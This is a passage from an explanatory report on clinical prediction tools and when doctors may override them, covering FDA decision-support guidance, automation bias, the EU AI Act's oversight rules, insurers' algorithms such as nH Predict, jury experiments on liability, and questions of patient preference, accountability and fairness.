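| Predicting future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same tool predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same tool also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Choosing between conservative care and a surgeon for long-term back pain | Choosing a care pathway for sudden back pain after an injury |
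| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

Cooley describes software that gives one recommendation as potentially exempt, but in slides for an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) class such software as failing the third criterion for exemption. It is still a device. The FDA has chosen not to regulate it, but this protection is weaker than an exemption because the agency could change its policy without a new law.

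The National Law Review points out that the guidance also does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap, since doctors who override a tool often do so because they think another option is appropriate. For a patient with a 12% risk of cardiovascular disease, taking a statin and declining one can both be reasonable.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

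American law firms have disagreed about whether the FDA still counts automation bias and urgency against a tool. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reported that the agency had removed its discussion of both from the third criterion, which would let more software avoid regulation. Cooley reported that the agency had moved automation bias to the fourth criterion.

The guidance supports Cooley. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA states that automation bias increases when a clinician must act urgently, because she has too little time to consider other information. The agency also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so removing urgency from the third does not free these tools from regulation.

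The FDA caused some of the confusion, because the 6 January version of its guidance still mentioned urgent decisions in one place under the third criterion. The agency deleted this when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth. The guidance lists a sepsis or stroke alarm as an example of a regulated device, even if the software analyses only information from the patient's record.

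Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aviation paper from 2004. There is now much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, including the experiments described earlier. But Cooley has a point about urgency, because the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

A tool regulated as a device can still act alone. Software that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease can do so if its maker satisfies the FDA. The American test therefore allows fixed rules but subjects them to more scrutiny than advice that a clinician has time to question.

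### Human oversight in Europe

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

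The article requires that someone be able to reverse the system's output, but it gives this power to whoever is assigned oversight, who need not be the doctor treating the patient. A hospital could perhaps still require its emergency doctors to follow a tool as a fixed rule, as long as a senior colleague could reverse its decisions. Courts might take a stricter view. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people biometrically, so it does not require a second reader for medical scans.

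Making clinicians aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on makers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a software company cannot control how many patients a hospital gives each doctor. The article also does not mention automation neglect, and a warning against over-reliance would have done little to help the Kenyan clinicians who disregarded good advice.

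These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. According to the law firm CMS, the requirements will now apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

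Medical device companies had asked for their AI products to be regulated under device law alone. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, EU legislators rejected this, so most medical AI will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that their makers may certify without an outside assessor. This could change again before 2028, because the Commission has proposed revising device law so that the AI Act applies to medical devices only to a limited extent.

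### Insurers' algorithms

Even if a doctor is free to override her own hospital's tool, an insurer's tool may determine what care her patient receives. If the insurer refuses to pay for further care and the patient cannot afford it, the insurer's decision has much the same effect as a fixed rule.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it had used the algorithm to stop paying for older patients' care against their doctors' advice. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is only a guide.

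The complaint says the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than nine in ten refusals were reversed when patients appealed. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. This is the problem of selective labels again, since patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The reversals suggest that many of the contested refusals were wrong, but they don't show how often the tool was wrong overall.

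Even an accurate prediction would be a bad reason for an insurer to stop paying on a particular day. If a tool correctly predicts that the median stay for a certain kind of patient is 17 days, half of these patients will need longer, and an insurer that stopped paying then would cut them off too early.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not establish whether the allegations were true.

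California has since limited such tools through its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect on 1 January 2025. Insurers may use AI to review requests for care, but the AI must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

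The Act resembles the one-directional overrides described in the previous section, because it appears to let software approve care but not refuse it. That protects patients from the more dangerous mistake, which is wrongly refusing care. But a reviewer who has only a few seconds for each case could approve the software's refusals without considering them, and the law would then change little beyond who signs the refusal letter.

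The Act would probably not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case even if they had lived in California, because federal rules generally override state rules for Medicare Advantage. In February 2024, however, federal officials took a similar position, telling Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care but could not end payment based on the prediction alone.

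### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor. A tool's advice may affect how a jury sees that question, but does not settle it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor who received advice from an AI system and whose patient then came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

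When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not similarly protect doctors. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a clear reason to follow the AI when it recommends standard treatment, but less reason than one might expect to reject it when it doesn't.

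In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decide whether he had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who decided he had not.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
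| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct alarm clearly made the radiologist look worse. An AI that made the same mistake gave him little or no protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

These results give radiologists a reason to act on every alarm. If a radiologist dismisses an alarm and is wrong, there will be a record that the software was right. If he orders an unnecessary scan, the patient is much less likely to sue. An advisory tool can thus become almost a rule when it raises an alarm, because doctors are formally free to dismiss the alarm but afraid to. This pressure would reduce missed diagnoses but also lead to more needless tests.

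It could also make some radiologists reluctant to use AI at all. Based on the brain-bleed figures, participants would on average judge a radiologist's misses more harshly than if he had worked without AI, provided the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds he missed. He might still face fewer lawsuits overall if the AI helped him miss fewer bleeds.

Information about the tool's accuracy can reduce this pressure. In the brain-bleed case, fewer participants sided against a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alarm if they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Good hospital records of how often the alarms are wrong may therefore help doctors defend a reasonable override. A note of the doctor's reasons, written at the time, may also help.

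Both experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. The participants read short accounts and answered alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Many claims also end in a settlement rather than a verdict. But doctors may respond to what they think a jury would do, even if few ever face one.

### Schwab's case for giving up judgement

In *Improving Clinical Decision Making by Excising the Physician's Judgment* (2006), the philosopher Abraham Schwab argues that doctors should make much more use of statistical prediction rules. He reasons that these rules generally match or outperform the best experts, partly because even an excellent doctor is inconsistent. Using them could give every patient predictions at least as good as a top expert's. A doctor who prefers her own intuition exposes patients to avoidable mistakes, and good treatments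 do less good if doctors choose among them badly.

Schwab's main example is a table that estimates whether prostate cancer has spread, which affects the choice between surgery and radiotherapy. The table uses the stage of the cancer, a blood test and a grade based on how the cancer cells look. Its developers built it from 4,133 cases at three centres. A doctor who judges intuitively might be swayed if her last three patients all had cancer that had spread, but those cases would not change the table's estimate.

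The argument is persuasive when a rule predicts better than the doctor, because her confidence or pride in her skill doesn't justify giving a patient a worse estimate. But Schwab's premise is too general. Diagnostic rules have rarely done better than doctors who could examine the patient, so deferring to every such rule would not benefit patients.

The evidence also has to come from patients like hers. The developers of the prostate table checked it on random samples from the same 4,133 cases, and Schwab accepts that testing it on new cases would give stronger evidence. Epic's sepsis model performed badly when it was used at another hospital. The duty to defer is therefore strongest for a rule that has passed external validation and outperformed clinicians who could examine the patient.

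Schwab's article is also more moderate than its title. He says that the probability does not automatically determine the treatment, because doctors will view the same probability differently for a man of 70 and a man of 45. So he wants doctors to give up their own judgement of how likely the cancer is to have spread, but to keep using their judgement when deciding on treatment.

### Patients who weigh outcomes differently

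Part of the difference between Schwab's two patients is factual, because the younger man has more years of life to gain from a cure. But two men of the same age and health can still disagree about which outcome would be worse.

Suppose two men of 70 each have a 40% chance that their cancer is still confined to the prostate. For simplicity, assume surgery benefits them only if the cancer is confined, and otherwise causes only side effects such as incontinence. The first man says he would accept four useless operations for one that worked. The second dreads incontinence and would accept only one. The threshold formula from the first section converts these answers into the lowest chance of success at which each man should have surgery.

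| | Benefit compared with harm | Threshold | Choice at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 4 to 1 | 20% | Surgery |
| Second man | 1 to 1 | 50% | No surgery |

Both men accept the figure of 40%, and neither choice overrides the prediction. A doctor who knows that the second man fears surgery should leave the estimate alone and use his threshold. She may be tempted to tell him that the cancer has probably spread further than the table suggests, which would get him the treatment he prefers, but for a false reason. It would also put a misleading estimate in his record, which could affect later decisions.

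Real patients will rarely have an exact ratio in mind, and their answers may depend on how the doctor describes the side effects. She can still ask which outcome worries them most, then check whether the choice would change across a plausible range of thresholds. If the chance of success were 80%, both men would choose surgery, and she would not need to know their preferences more precisely.

Patients' values are therefore a stronger objection to a single compulsory threshold than to a binding estimate. A tool can even take preferences as an input. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences. Someone still has to find out what the patient wants, which is hard to do with a tick-box if the patient is frightened or has not understood the choice.

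Consent also limits any rule. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. Even when a fixed rule binds the doctor, an adult who can make the decision may refuse treatment, such as a statin, whatever their risk score.

Patients do not have the same right to demand treatment. The man in the first section with an 8% risk may want a statin more than most people above the 10% threshold do. A health service could still refuse to pay if the money would do more good elsewhere, but it should then defend the threshold as a way of sharing resources, rather than tell him that the drug would be wrong for him.

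### Who answers for the decision?

If a patient is harmed, someone should be able to explain the decision, remedy the harm where possible and pay any compensation due. A formula can't do any of these things, so some people conclude that a doctor must always have the final say.

The people who impose a rule can answer for it. If a hospital forbids its doctors to override a score, its managers have made the decision in advance for every patient the rule covers. When following the score leads to a bad result, it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had no power to change it. Someone with the authority to change the rule should explain why the hospital adopted it and what the hospital will do about the failure.

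The doctor remains responsible for the parts she controls. If she adds up a score wrongly, as one doctor did in the Dutch trial of the HEART score, she should answer for the mistake. The hospital would answer for choosing the score and its threshold, and the maker of a commercial tool would answer for the accuracy of what it told the hospital.

Giving a doctor the final say can make responsibility less clear. If she has 30 seconds to approve a recommendation she cannot check, her approval mainly makes her the person to blame. A hospital must give her enough time, information and authority to disagree if it is to hold her responsible for overriding a recommendation or failing to override it.

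Responsibility therefore requires a hospital to decide in advance who is accountable for what, but not to let doctors override every tool. It also gives some support to an emergency exception, even under a strict rule. For example, a doctor who can see that a blood thinner would probably kill her patient should not have to give it while she waits for a committee.

### Treating like cases alike

Fairness is often a reason to follow the rule. In the heart-attack study, a high-risk patient's chance of being tested depended partly on which staff were on duty when he arrived. Two patients with the same risk and preferences should get the same care, and a rule can achieve this more reliably than doctors who each have their own threshold.

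Doctors' freedom to override a score can also favour patients who know how to ask. Suppose two women have the same score, just below the threshold for a scan. One questions the doctor confidently and gets an exception, while the other accepts the decision. The exception may be justified if the first woman told him about a relevant symptom, but if she was only more persistent, following the rule would have been fairer.

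Some differences in treatment are fair, however. The two men with prostate cancer make different choices because they care about different things, and giving both the same treatment would ignore this. An exception based on contextual information can also be fair if the doctor would make it for any patient in the same situation.

A rule can treat like cases differently. The algorithm that selected patients for extra care applied the same formula to everyone but gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. A hospital that wants to treat patients equally therefore has to check both its rule and its doctors' exceptions by comparing equally ill patients and finding out which of them get the treatment they want.
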